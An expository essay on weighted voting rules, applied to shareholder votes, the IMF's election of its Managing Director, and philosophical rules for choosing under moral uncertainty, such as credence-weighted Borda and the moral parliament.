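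The gains from changing the voting rule are small, at 1% to 3% of a shareholder's success, but shares are expensive. At Apple, changing from plurality to Borda would raise the tenth-largest shareholder's average rank index by 0.0121. Moving up to fifth place under plurality would raise it by slightly less and would require buying another 1.41% of the company, which cost around $38 billion in January 2022.

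How much these results matter in practice depends on how often shareholders choose among several options. Most votes at company meetings are yes-or-no decisions on a proposal that a few people have already settled in private. Hörner, Mayer and Napel reply that the private stage often resembles one of the four rules, for example when participants compare candidates in pairs or focus on the two with the most support. They also point out that the averages include many profiles in which the voters mostly agree. If a company holds a vote only when voters disagree, the 1% to 3% understates how much the choice of rule matters.

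### Electing the head of the IMF

The Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial difficulty, is a real example of a weighted committee that chooses among three options. It has 24 directors. The United States, China, Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia each have their own director, and the other 17 directors each represent a group of countries and cast all of the group's votes together. The IMF calls a member's financial contribution its quota, which is unrelated to the quota of a voting rule. Each member has one vote for every 100,000 units of its IMF quota, plus an equal share of the 5.5% of votes divided among all members.

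The board elects the Managing Director, who chairs it and runs the Fund. Every Managing Director so far has been a European whom European governments agreed on informally with the United States. After complaints from emerging economies, the IMF announced in 2016 that the board would choose from a shortlist of three candidates. The board aims for consensus but may decide "by a majority of the votes cast".

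The IMF's rules do not say what a majority means with three candidates, and it did not clarify this when researchers asked. Mayer and Napel (2020), in *Weighted voting on the IMF Managing Director*, give an example in which the candidates have 28.91%, 40.43% and 30.66% of the votes. Under plurality, the second candidate wins. Under a runoff, the first candidate drops out, and that candidate's supporters decide which of the other two wins. Pairwise votes could produce yet another result.

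The researchers assume that formal votes matter even if the board always announces a consensus, because directors negotiate with the likely result of a vote in mind. They compare plurality, a runoff and Copeland. With 24 directors and six possible rankings for each, there are 6²⁴ profiles, or about 4.7 billion billion, so the researchers estimate the results from random samples. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) gives exact methods for a related problem, calculating the Banzhaf and Shapley indices for groups of machine-learning models that vote on a label by plurality, but only when every model has one vote.

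A reform of the IMF quotas, which took effect in the same year as the new selection process, raised China's share of the votes from 3.80% to 6.07% and changed other members' shares by less. In their study of weight classes, Kurz and colleagues found that the old and new weights elect different Managing Directors in about 5% of all profiles. Plurality and Copeland elect different ones in almost 15%, so the choice between these two rules, which the IMF leaves open by not defining "majority", affects the result about three times as often as the reform does.

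The influence figures show who gains from each interpretation. The arrows lead from the weights before the reform to those after it.

| Director for | Share of votes | Plurality | Copeland | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.72% → 16.47% | 0.713 → 0.703 | 0.688 → 0.679 | 0.674 → 0.665 |
| China | 3.80% → 6.07% | 0.122 → 0.197 | 0.134 → 0.214 | 0.140 → 0.221 |
| Germany | 5.80% → 5.31% | 0.185 → 0.172 | 0.202 → 0.188 | 0.210 → 0.195 |
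| Saudi Arabia | 2.80% → 2.01% | 0.090 → 0.065 | 0.099 → 0.072 | 0.105 → 0.077 |

China's influence rose by roughly 60% under every rule, in line with its votes, and Saudi Arabia's fell by about 27%. The United States' influence is greatest under plurality and smallest under a runoff, while the reverse is true for the other 23 directors. For 20 of the 24 directors, the choice of rule affects influence more than the reform did. The reform mattered more for China, for Saudi Arabia and for two of the country groups, which Brazil and the Netherlands lead.

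The United States has 16.5% of the votes on the IMF board but about 70% of a dictator's influence, because the other directors' votes largely cancel out if their rankings are independent. In a vote on two options, the lead among the other 23 directors then has a standard deviation of about 18.5 percentage points. The United States decides the result whenever this lead is smaller than its own 16.47 points, which happens about 63% of the time.

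Mayer and Napel also calculate the directors' success, which they measure with an average rank index. The index for the United States is 0.823 under plurality, 0.811 under Copeland and 0.799 under a runoff. The difference of 0.024 between plurality and a runoff is larger than the difference, under plurality, between the director with 4.33% of the votes and the one with 2.54%.

Plurality gives every director the best chance of electing their favourite, but it also gives everyone except the United States the highest risk of getting their last choice. Compared with a runoff, plurality barely raises Germany's chance of getting its favourite, from 42.2% to 42.4%, but raises its chance of getting its last choice from 26.4% to 28.8%.

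### Vote shares since the reform, and the Board of Governors

The division of votes has hardly changed since 2016. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, lists current figures from the IMF's website: 16.49% for the United States, 6.14% for Japan, 6.08% for China and 5.31% for Germany. A further review in December 2023 resulted in an agreement to increase IMF quotas. But the shares still differ substantially from those given by the Fund's own formula, which depends mainly on a country's GDP and its openness to the world economy.

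Because shares are so hard to renegotiate, Petróczy looks at changing the required majority instead. He studies the Board of Governors, in which all 191 members vote separately. The Board usually decides by more than half of the votes but needs 85% for some important matters. For each required majority from 50% to 87%, Petróczy calculates every country's Banzhaf index for yes-or-no decisions, scales the indices to add up to 100%, and compares them with the countries' vote shares.

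| Country | Share of votes | Share of influence at 50% | Share of influence at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Norway | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

With a required majority of 50%, the United States has a much larger share of the influence than of the votes, at the expense of the other large members. Shares of influence and votes match best when the required majority is 58% or 59%, depending on how the difference is measured. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the influence, and every country's share of influence is within a factor of 1.03 of its share of the votes.

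Raising the required majority from 50% to 58% would make decisions harder to reach. About half of all possible combinations of countries can pass a proposal at 50%, compared with 26% at 58%. A proposal's supporters may therefore care less than its opponents about matching influence to votes.

The United States alone can block any important decision that requires 85% of the votes, because the other 190 members hold only 83.51%. Germany cannot, yet the index is the same for both. The largest members have equal values because so few combinations reach 85%, and most of those that do would fail if any one large member left. The index measures each country's share of the decisive votes, and a veto over decisions that would rarely pass anyway adds little to that share.

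Petróczy's calculation also covers only two options. On the Executive Board, where three candidates compete, changing the voting rule can shift influence even if the required majority stays at one half.

### Are all rankings equally likely?

The influence figures so far, and most of the success figures, assume impartial culture, meaning that each bloc is equally likely to have any ranking and that the blocs' rankings are independent. Kurz and colleagues acknowledge in their earlier version that this assumption has limited empirical support.

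The researchers defend this approach as a way of judging a constitution. Alliances, candidates and political ties change, but voting weights and rules last for years. To judge whether the rules themselves favour certain members, one should therefore leave out what is known about the members' views, as if from behind a "veil of ignorance". The resulting figures describe how evenly the rules treat members, and the researchers warn against reading them as estimates of who will have the most influence in the next election.

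This defence is stronger for equal likelihood than for independence. If nobody knows which candidates will stand, there is no reason to expect one ranking more than another. But committee members usually discuss a decision before they vote, and members with similar interests are likely to agree whoever the candidates are.

If the IMF directors for Germany, France and the United Kingdom and those for the groups led by the Netherlands, Italy and Sweden always ranked the candidates alike, they would form a bloc with 26.2% of the votes after the reform. In a vote on two options, with everyone else still independent, this bloc would decide the result about 74% of the time, and the United States would decide it about 26% of the time instead of 63%. Petróczy cites a 2005 study by Strand and Rapkin, which also found that a unified European bloc could rival or surpass American influence. Managing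 Directors have traditionally been European, which is a reason to take this case seriously.

Kurz and colleagues test a milder and more general kind of agreement. An urn holds six balls, one for each ranking of three options. The first bloc draws a ball, adopts its ranking and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The next bloc then draws from seven balls, so it is twice as likely to pick the first bloc's ranking as any other single ranking. With three blocs, the chance that all three share a ranking is 11%, compared with 3% if they chose independently, and the chance that all three rankings differ is 36% instead of 56%.

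For two options, this method gives another well-known measure, the Shapley–Shubik index. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced it in 1954, and it gives each bloc of the hiring committee ⅓ instead of ½. For three options, the influences in the hiring committee change as follows:

| Rule | Independent rankings | Rankings that resemble each other |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.67, 0.44, 0.44 | 0.57, 0.39, 0.39 |
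| Plurality with a runoff | 0.56, 0.56, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.43 |
| Borda | 0.68, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.62, 0.55, 0.30 |
| Copeland | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.47 |

Influence falls because a single bloc can rarely change a decision the others agree on. The comparison between the rules stays almost the same, and Borda is still best for the two larger blocs and worst for the smallest.

Changing the assumption about how far the directors' views are related halves the influence of the United States under plurality on the IMF's Executive Board, from 0.70 to 0.35. Every other director still has the most influence under a runoff, and for most directors the choice of rule still matters more than the 2016 reform. The United States, however, now has the most influence under Copeland rather than plurality. The advice to the other directors therefore depends less on this assumption than the advice to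 the United States does.

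## Degrees of belief as weights: choosing under moral uncertainty

A single person can face a weighted vote too. Someone unsure whether eating meat is wrong may find several moral theories plausible, and those theories may rank the dishes on a menu differently. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed treating this as a voting problem in which the theories are the voters, the options are the candidates, and each theory's weight is the person's credence in it, or how strongly they believe it is true. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, represents credences as numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so a theory with a credence of 0.4 counts as a bloc with 40% of the votes.

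The analogy with voting has limits. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) lists moral uncertainty among the problems in which one decision-maker combines several rankings, and treats these as questions of rational choice, not ethics. There are also no voters who could misreport their rankings, so the Borda rule's weakness against strategic voting is no objection here, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out in *Moral Uncertainty*.

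If every moral theory measured its options on a common scale, MacAskill and colleagues would not use a vote. A person could multiply each theory's values by their credence in it and choose the option with the highest expected value. But some theories are ordinal, meaning that they only rank options. On Kant's ethics, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it is doubtful that one of these gaps is larger than the other. Other theories measure such gaps but have no common unit. A rights-based theory forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing, requires it. Nothing seems to settle whether the choice matters more on one theory than on the other. A vote avoids both problems because it uses only the rankings and the credences.

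### Following the most credible theory

Under My Favourite Theory, a person follows the moral theory in which they have the most credence. In voting terms, the largest bloc decides alone, however small its share. Plurality instead adds up the weight of all blocs with the same first choice.

What My Favourite Theory recommends depends on how one divides up the theories. Suppose a person has credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in theories that favour *A*, *B* and *C*, so the rule chooses *A*. The person then notices that the first theory has two versions, each with a credence of 0.20, and that both favour *A*. The theory that favours *B* now has the most credence, so the rule switches to *B*, although the person is as confident as before that *A* is right. An uneven division has this effect only if the larger version falls below 0.35. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry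 and Ord (2021) give a more extreme case, in which someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10% in egoism. The rule recommends egoism, even if all ten versions of utilitarianism forbid what egoism requires.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one if and only if the person is certain never to face a choice in which the theories prescribe different things. MacAskill objected with an example about prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. A person may be almost certain of this view but unsure how much more the benefits matter. The possible answers could prescribe different things in some future choice, so they count as separate theories, and utilitarianism can have more credence than any one of them.

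Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. One is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, which leads to cyclic choices. The other is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, in which case there is a natural way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Gustafsson adds that a bias against theories with an arbitrary element may be justified. This is hard to accept at the credences in the example. Doubt about the exact form of prioritarianism is a reason to have less credence in it, but the person has already taken that doubt into account and is still almost certain that some form of it is true.

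### Choosing the option most likely to be right

My Favourite Option chooses the option that is most likely to be right. If every theory has a single first choice, this is weighted plurality. Splitting the theory that favours *A* into two versions that both favour *A* changes nothing, because *A* still has a total credence of 0.40. But the rule is open to vote splitting among options. If the two versions favoured slightly different options, each option would have 0.20, and *B* would win with 0.35.

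Newberry and Ord compare the two rules in a case about Kira, who is ordering dinner and has credence in four views.

| View | Credence | Permissible dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

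My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible, against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. These chances add up to more than 100% because one view permits two dishes. My Favourite Option then works like approval voting, with each theory's weight counted towards every option it permits.

MacAskill and colleagues reject both rules because of a case about a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can find him guilty (*A*), call for a retrial (*B*) or find him innocent (*C*). She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that ranks *A*>*B*>*C*, 34% in common-sense morality, which ranks *B*>*C*>*A*, and 31% in a theory of duties that ranks *C*>*B*>*A*. Both rules choose *A*.

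They argue that a rule should use information about lower rankings when the theories provide it, and that both rules are unsatisfactory because neither does. Julia thinks *B* almost as likely to be best as *A*. She is also certain that *B* is at least second best, while she has 65% credence that *A* is the worst option.

The third premise is the questionable one. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, suggests that a moral theory need only divide options into permissible and impermissible ones. An extreme libertarian theory, for example, might consist only of absolute prohibitions and rank nothing beyond that. Such theories have no second-best option, and My Favourite Option uses all the information they contain. This does not help in Julia's case, where all three theories rank the options fully and the rule ignores most of what she believes.

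### Pairwise comparisons and changes of mind

Methods that elect the Condorcet winner get Julia's case right, because she has 65% credence that *B* is better than *A* and 69% that it is better than *C*. MacAskill and colleagues consider these methods the gold standard in voting theory, but reject them for moral uncertainty because credences change far more often than electorates do.

Their argument starts from a condition called Updating Consistency. If a person becomes more confident in a theory and reduces all other credences in proportion, the result must not get worse according to that theory. Violating this condition amounts to the no-show paradox, so by Moulin's theorem every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner violates the condition when there are four or more options.

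In their example, a military commander called Jane must take aid through enemy territory. She can first bomb a hospital to distract the enemy (*A*), first bomb an ammunition factory (*B*), set out moderately armed (*C*) or set out heavily armed (*D*). She has some credence in each of five moral theories.

| Theory | Ranking | Credence at first | Credence later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | *A*>*B*>*C*>*D* | 5/16 | 5/20 |
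| Consequentialism that ignores enemy soldiers' deaths | *D*>*A*>*B*>*C* | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | *D*>*A*>*C*>*B* | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | *B*>*C*>*D*>*A* | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | *C*>*D*>*B*>*A* | 1/16 | 5/20 |

At first, minimax chooses *D*, whose worst defeat is by 4/16. Then Jane hears new arguments for the last theory, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 5/20. Minimax now chooses *B*, whose worst defeat is by 2/20. The last theory ranks *B* below *D*, so the arguments for it have led to a choice that is worse by its own standard.

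Moulin's theorem doesn't settle whether the condition should take priority over choosing the Condorcet winner, which scoring rules sometimes fail to do. MacAskill and colleagues compare the choice with a tennis tournament in which one player beats everyone, but always in a final-set tiebreak. Another player loses to the first by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. They find it unclear which player deserves to win, and conclude that it isn't absurd to reject a Condorcet winner.

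### The argument for credence-weighted Borda

Under credence-weighted Borda, an option's score from each theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The person multiplies each score by their credence in the theory and adds the results. If no theory ranks options as tied, this elects the same option as the usual Borda count, which counts only the options ranked below. By the usual count, Julia's retrial wins with 1.34 points, against 0.96 for an acquittal and 0.70 for a conviction. Jane's choice under Borda moves from *A*, the last theory's worst option, to *D*, its second best.

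In the interview *Will MacAskill on Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill gives Updating Consistency as the key reason for preferring Borda. But My Favourite Option, another scoring rule, also meets this condition. (So does My Favourite Theory, because a theory that gains credence either leaves the favourite unchanged or becomes the favourite.) MacAskill and colleagues therefore add that a higher place must always earn more points, which rules out My Favourite Option. They also add Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if, for every pair, the person thinks each option equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies Cancellation.

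Cancellation is open to doubt. Suppose a person has 50% credence in a theory that ranks *A*>*B*>*C* and 50% in one that ranks *C*>*B*>*A*. The Borda rule gives a three-way tie, but *B* may seem the safer choice, since it cannot be the worst. A scoring rule that gives second place more than half a point would choose *B*. MacAskill and colleagues answer that preferring *B* is risk-averse. They defend maximising expected value, which is risk-neutral, when theories share a scale, so they want the same neutrality here. A reader who rejects risk neutrality has no reason to limit second place to half a point, as Borda does.

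Borda's higher dictator threshold also means that someone 60% confident in a theory may rationally act against it, even with only three options.

### How many options are there?

Under the Borda rule, splitting a theory cannot change the winner, but splitting an option can. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a runaway train that will kill five people if Sophie does nothing (*A*). She can instead flick a switch that diverts the train onto a track where it will kill one person (*B*), or push a large man in front of it (*C*). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks *B*>*C*>*A*, 30% in a simple Kantian theory that ranks *A* first and treats the other two as equally wrong, and 30% in a more sophisticated Kantian theory that ranks *A*>*B*>*C*.

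The scores, in percentage points of credence, are 50 for *B*, 40 for *A* and −90 for *C*, so Sophie should flick the switch. Now suppose that she can flick it to the left or to the right, with the same effect. With four options, *A* has 60 points and each way of flicking the switch has 50, so Sophie should now do nothing.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that Borda needs a measure over the options, which gives each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. An option's score under a theory is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If each of the three original options has size 1/3, *B* wins with 16⅔ points to 13⅓ for *A*. Dividing *B* into two halves of size 1/6 each leaves both scores unchanged. The measure also lets Borda handle infinitely many options, because their sizes can still add up to 1.

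But with a measure, the result depends on the sizes one chooses. In Sophie's case, the size of *C* alone decides between *A* and *B*. *B* wins if that size is more than 2/7, and *A* wins if it is less. Whether Sophie should flick the switch therefore depends on the size assigned to pushing the man, an option that no theory ranks first.

Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep irrelevant empirical features of a situation from affecting the result. Gustafsson considers setting the options' sizes by a person's original credences, before any evidence, about which options will arise. He finds it implausible that what one should do now depends on one's past credences. He also points out that a measure deals with dividing an option but not with adding a duplicate. If Sophie finds a second switch that does the same thing, and the new option is as large as each of the others, *C* shrinks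 from a third of the total to a quarter, and under Borda she should then do nothing. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls Borda's sensitivity to such near-copies implausible and instead weights each option by how often it comes first. Under that rule, *C* would have no weight.

Removing a losing option can also change the result. Suppose a manager has credences of 30%, 30% and 40% in theories that rank three applicants *A*>*B*>*C*, *B*>*C*>*A* and *C*>*A*>*B*. Borda chooses *C*, with 1.1 points to 1.0 for *A* and 0.9 for *B*. If *A* withdraws, *B* beats *C* by 60% to 40%. The rankings form a majority cycle, so any rule that picks the option with more credence behind it when two remain has the same problem, whichever applicant it chooses at first. Scoring each applicant against all conceivable options would avoid the problem, but nobody could calculate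 such a score. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept the inconsistency.

### Rankings without distances

Tarsney's other main objection is that Borda does not take ordinal theories seriously. He argues that its points are non-arbitrary only if real quantities underlie the rankings. On an ordinal theory, there is no fact about whether the step from first to second place is as large as the step from second to third, yet Borda gives one point for each. Maskin defends Borda on the grounds that options ranked between two others are evidence of a stronger preference, but this does not answer the objection, because an ordinal theory has no strength of preference.

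MacAskill and colleagues use Borda scores only to reach a decision, and deny that the scores measure how choiceworthy an option is on a theory. Since the scores also equal total pairwise support, one can calculate them without assigning distances between options. This answers the objection that the Borda rule invents quantities, but it does not explain why a theory should have more influence on the choice between two options when it ranks others between them.

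Tarsney also objects that dividing moral theories into ordinal and cardinal leaves out other ways they differ. Some have infinite values, some have several dimensions of value, and some leave certain options incomparable. MacAskill and colleagues set incomparable options aside when they define the Borda rule.

Tarsney proposes the McKelvey uncovered set as an alternative. It works like the weighted uncovered set, except that it counts only wins, ties and losses, not their size. An option is covered if another option beats it and does at least as well against all the others. The person may choose any option that is not covered. In Julia's case, the retrial covers both alternatives, so it is the only option she may choose.

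Tarsney argues that this rule mostly escapes the force of the objection about changes of mind. In Jane's case it does. At first *B* covers *C*, and the uncovered options are *A*, *B* and *D*. After the last theory gains credence, *A* covers *B*, and the uncovered options are *A*, *C* and *D*, so the last theory's favourite, *C*, has replaced its third choice, *B*.

The rule escapes Moulin's theorem partly because it can return several options instead of one. In the manager's case, all three applicants are uncovered as long as every theory's credence is below one half, so it makes no difference that one theory has 40% and the others 30%. If the person uses a fixed method to pick one option from the set, the combined rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, so Moulin's theorem applies again.

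### Rules that go wrong over a sequence of choices

Gustafsson argues that all these rules can lead a person to a plan that is worse on every theory in which they have any credence. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and is about to read a new argument that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%, with either equally likely. They then have to choose between going up and going down.

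| Situation | Choice | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument favours T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| The argument favours T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Either | Down | 4 | 4 |

Whichever theory the argument supports has 60% of the credence and ranks going up first. With only two options, My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option, Borda and any pairwise method, including the uncovered set, all choose up.

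But the plan can also be evaluated in advance. If T1 is true, the argument favours it with a probability of 0.6, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. The same calculation holds for T2. Going down is therefore the better plan according to both theories, and we can see this without comparing their units. The rules switch to going up as soon as a theory has more than half the credence, but going up is the better plan according to each theory only if the argument raises credence above three quarters.

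One reply is to make a plan at the start and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that the person would then ignore new moral evidence, and that nothing gives the starting point special authority over later choices. Borda applied to whole plans also recommends going down, but the right choice then depends on options the person can no longer reach. A critic could find it odd that the stakes depend on the argument, but Gustafsson constructs a longer example without this feature.

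The argument relies on expected values, so it applies only to theories that assign values with meaningful differences. It is therefore a stronger objection to using voting rules for such theories when they have no common unit than to using them for theories that only rank options. When there is no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues do not recommend Borda but rescale each theory so that its values have the same variance. With two options, however, this also favours the theory with more credence and leads to going up.

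### A parliament that votes by lottery

Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain, and may trade votes or suggest new options, before each casts one vote. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

This method has no threshold at which the choice switches from one option to another. Suppose the theories that favour *A*, *B* and *C* have credences of 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29, and 0.02 moves from the first theory to the second. Under My Favourite Option, the choice changes from *A* to *B*. In the lottery, if the delegates vote for their favourites, *A*'s chance falls from 36% to 34% and *B*'s rises from 35% to 37%. Splitting a theory or an option does no harm either, because two versions of a theory together have as many delegates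 as the undivided theory, and two versions of an option share its chance between them.

The lottery also gives the delegates a reason to compromise. Suppose a theory with 60% of the delegates values its favourite at 1, a compromise at 0.9 and the other side's favourite at 0, and the other side's values mirror these. Under plurality, the larger side can elect its favourite. In the lottery, if each side votes for its own favourite, the larger side's expected value is only 0.6 and the smaller side's is 0.4, so both prefer the compromise. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the lentil curry, which no view strongly opposes. This is a judgement, since the case does not specify how much each view has at stake. Such bargaining uses more information than Borda does, because each theory must measure how much better one option is than another.

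Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament that decides each question separately can make a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. A single vote on all of one's future decisions would solve this, but nobody could work out the result.

One objection to the lottery is that it may select an option with hardly any support. If the delegates for a theory with 5% credence refuse every compromise, a person using the lottery has a 5% chance of acting on that theory each time. Over 14 such decisions, the person would more likely than not act on it at least once. The incentive to bargain reduces this risk, since the other delegates will make concessions to keep an option they strongly oppose out of the lottery, but it cannot remove the risk when no compromise exists.

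Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should bargain and vote as if a lottery would decide, while the person actually follows the option with the most votes. Real delegates would soon discover the deception, but the person can stipulate that imaginary ones don't know about it. This keeps the incentive to compromise and removes the chance of acting on an option that almost every theory rejects. It also brings back the threshold, so if the delegates behind *A*, *B* and *C* find no compromise, moving 0.02 of belief from the first theory to the second again changes the choice from *A* to *B*.
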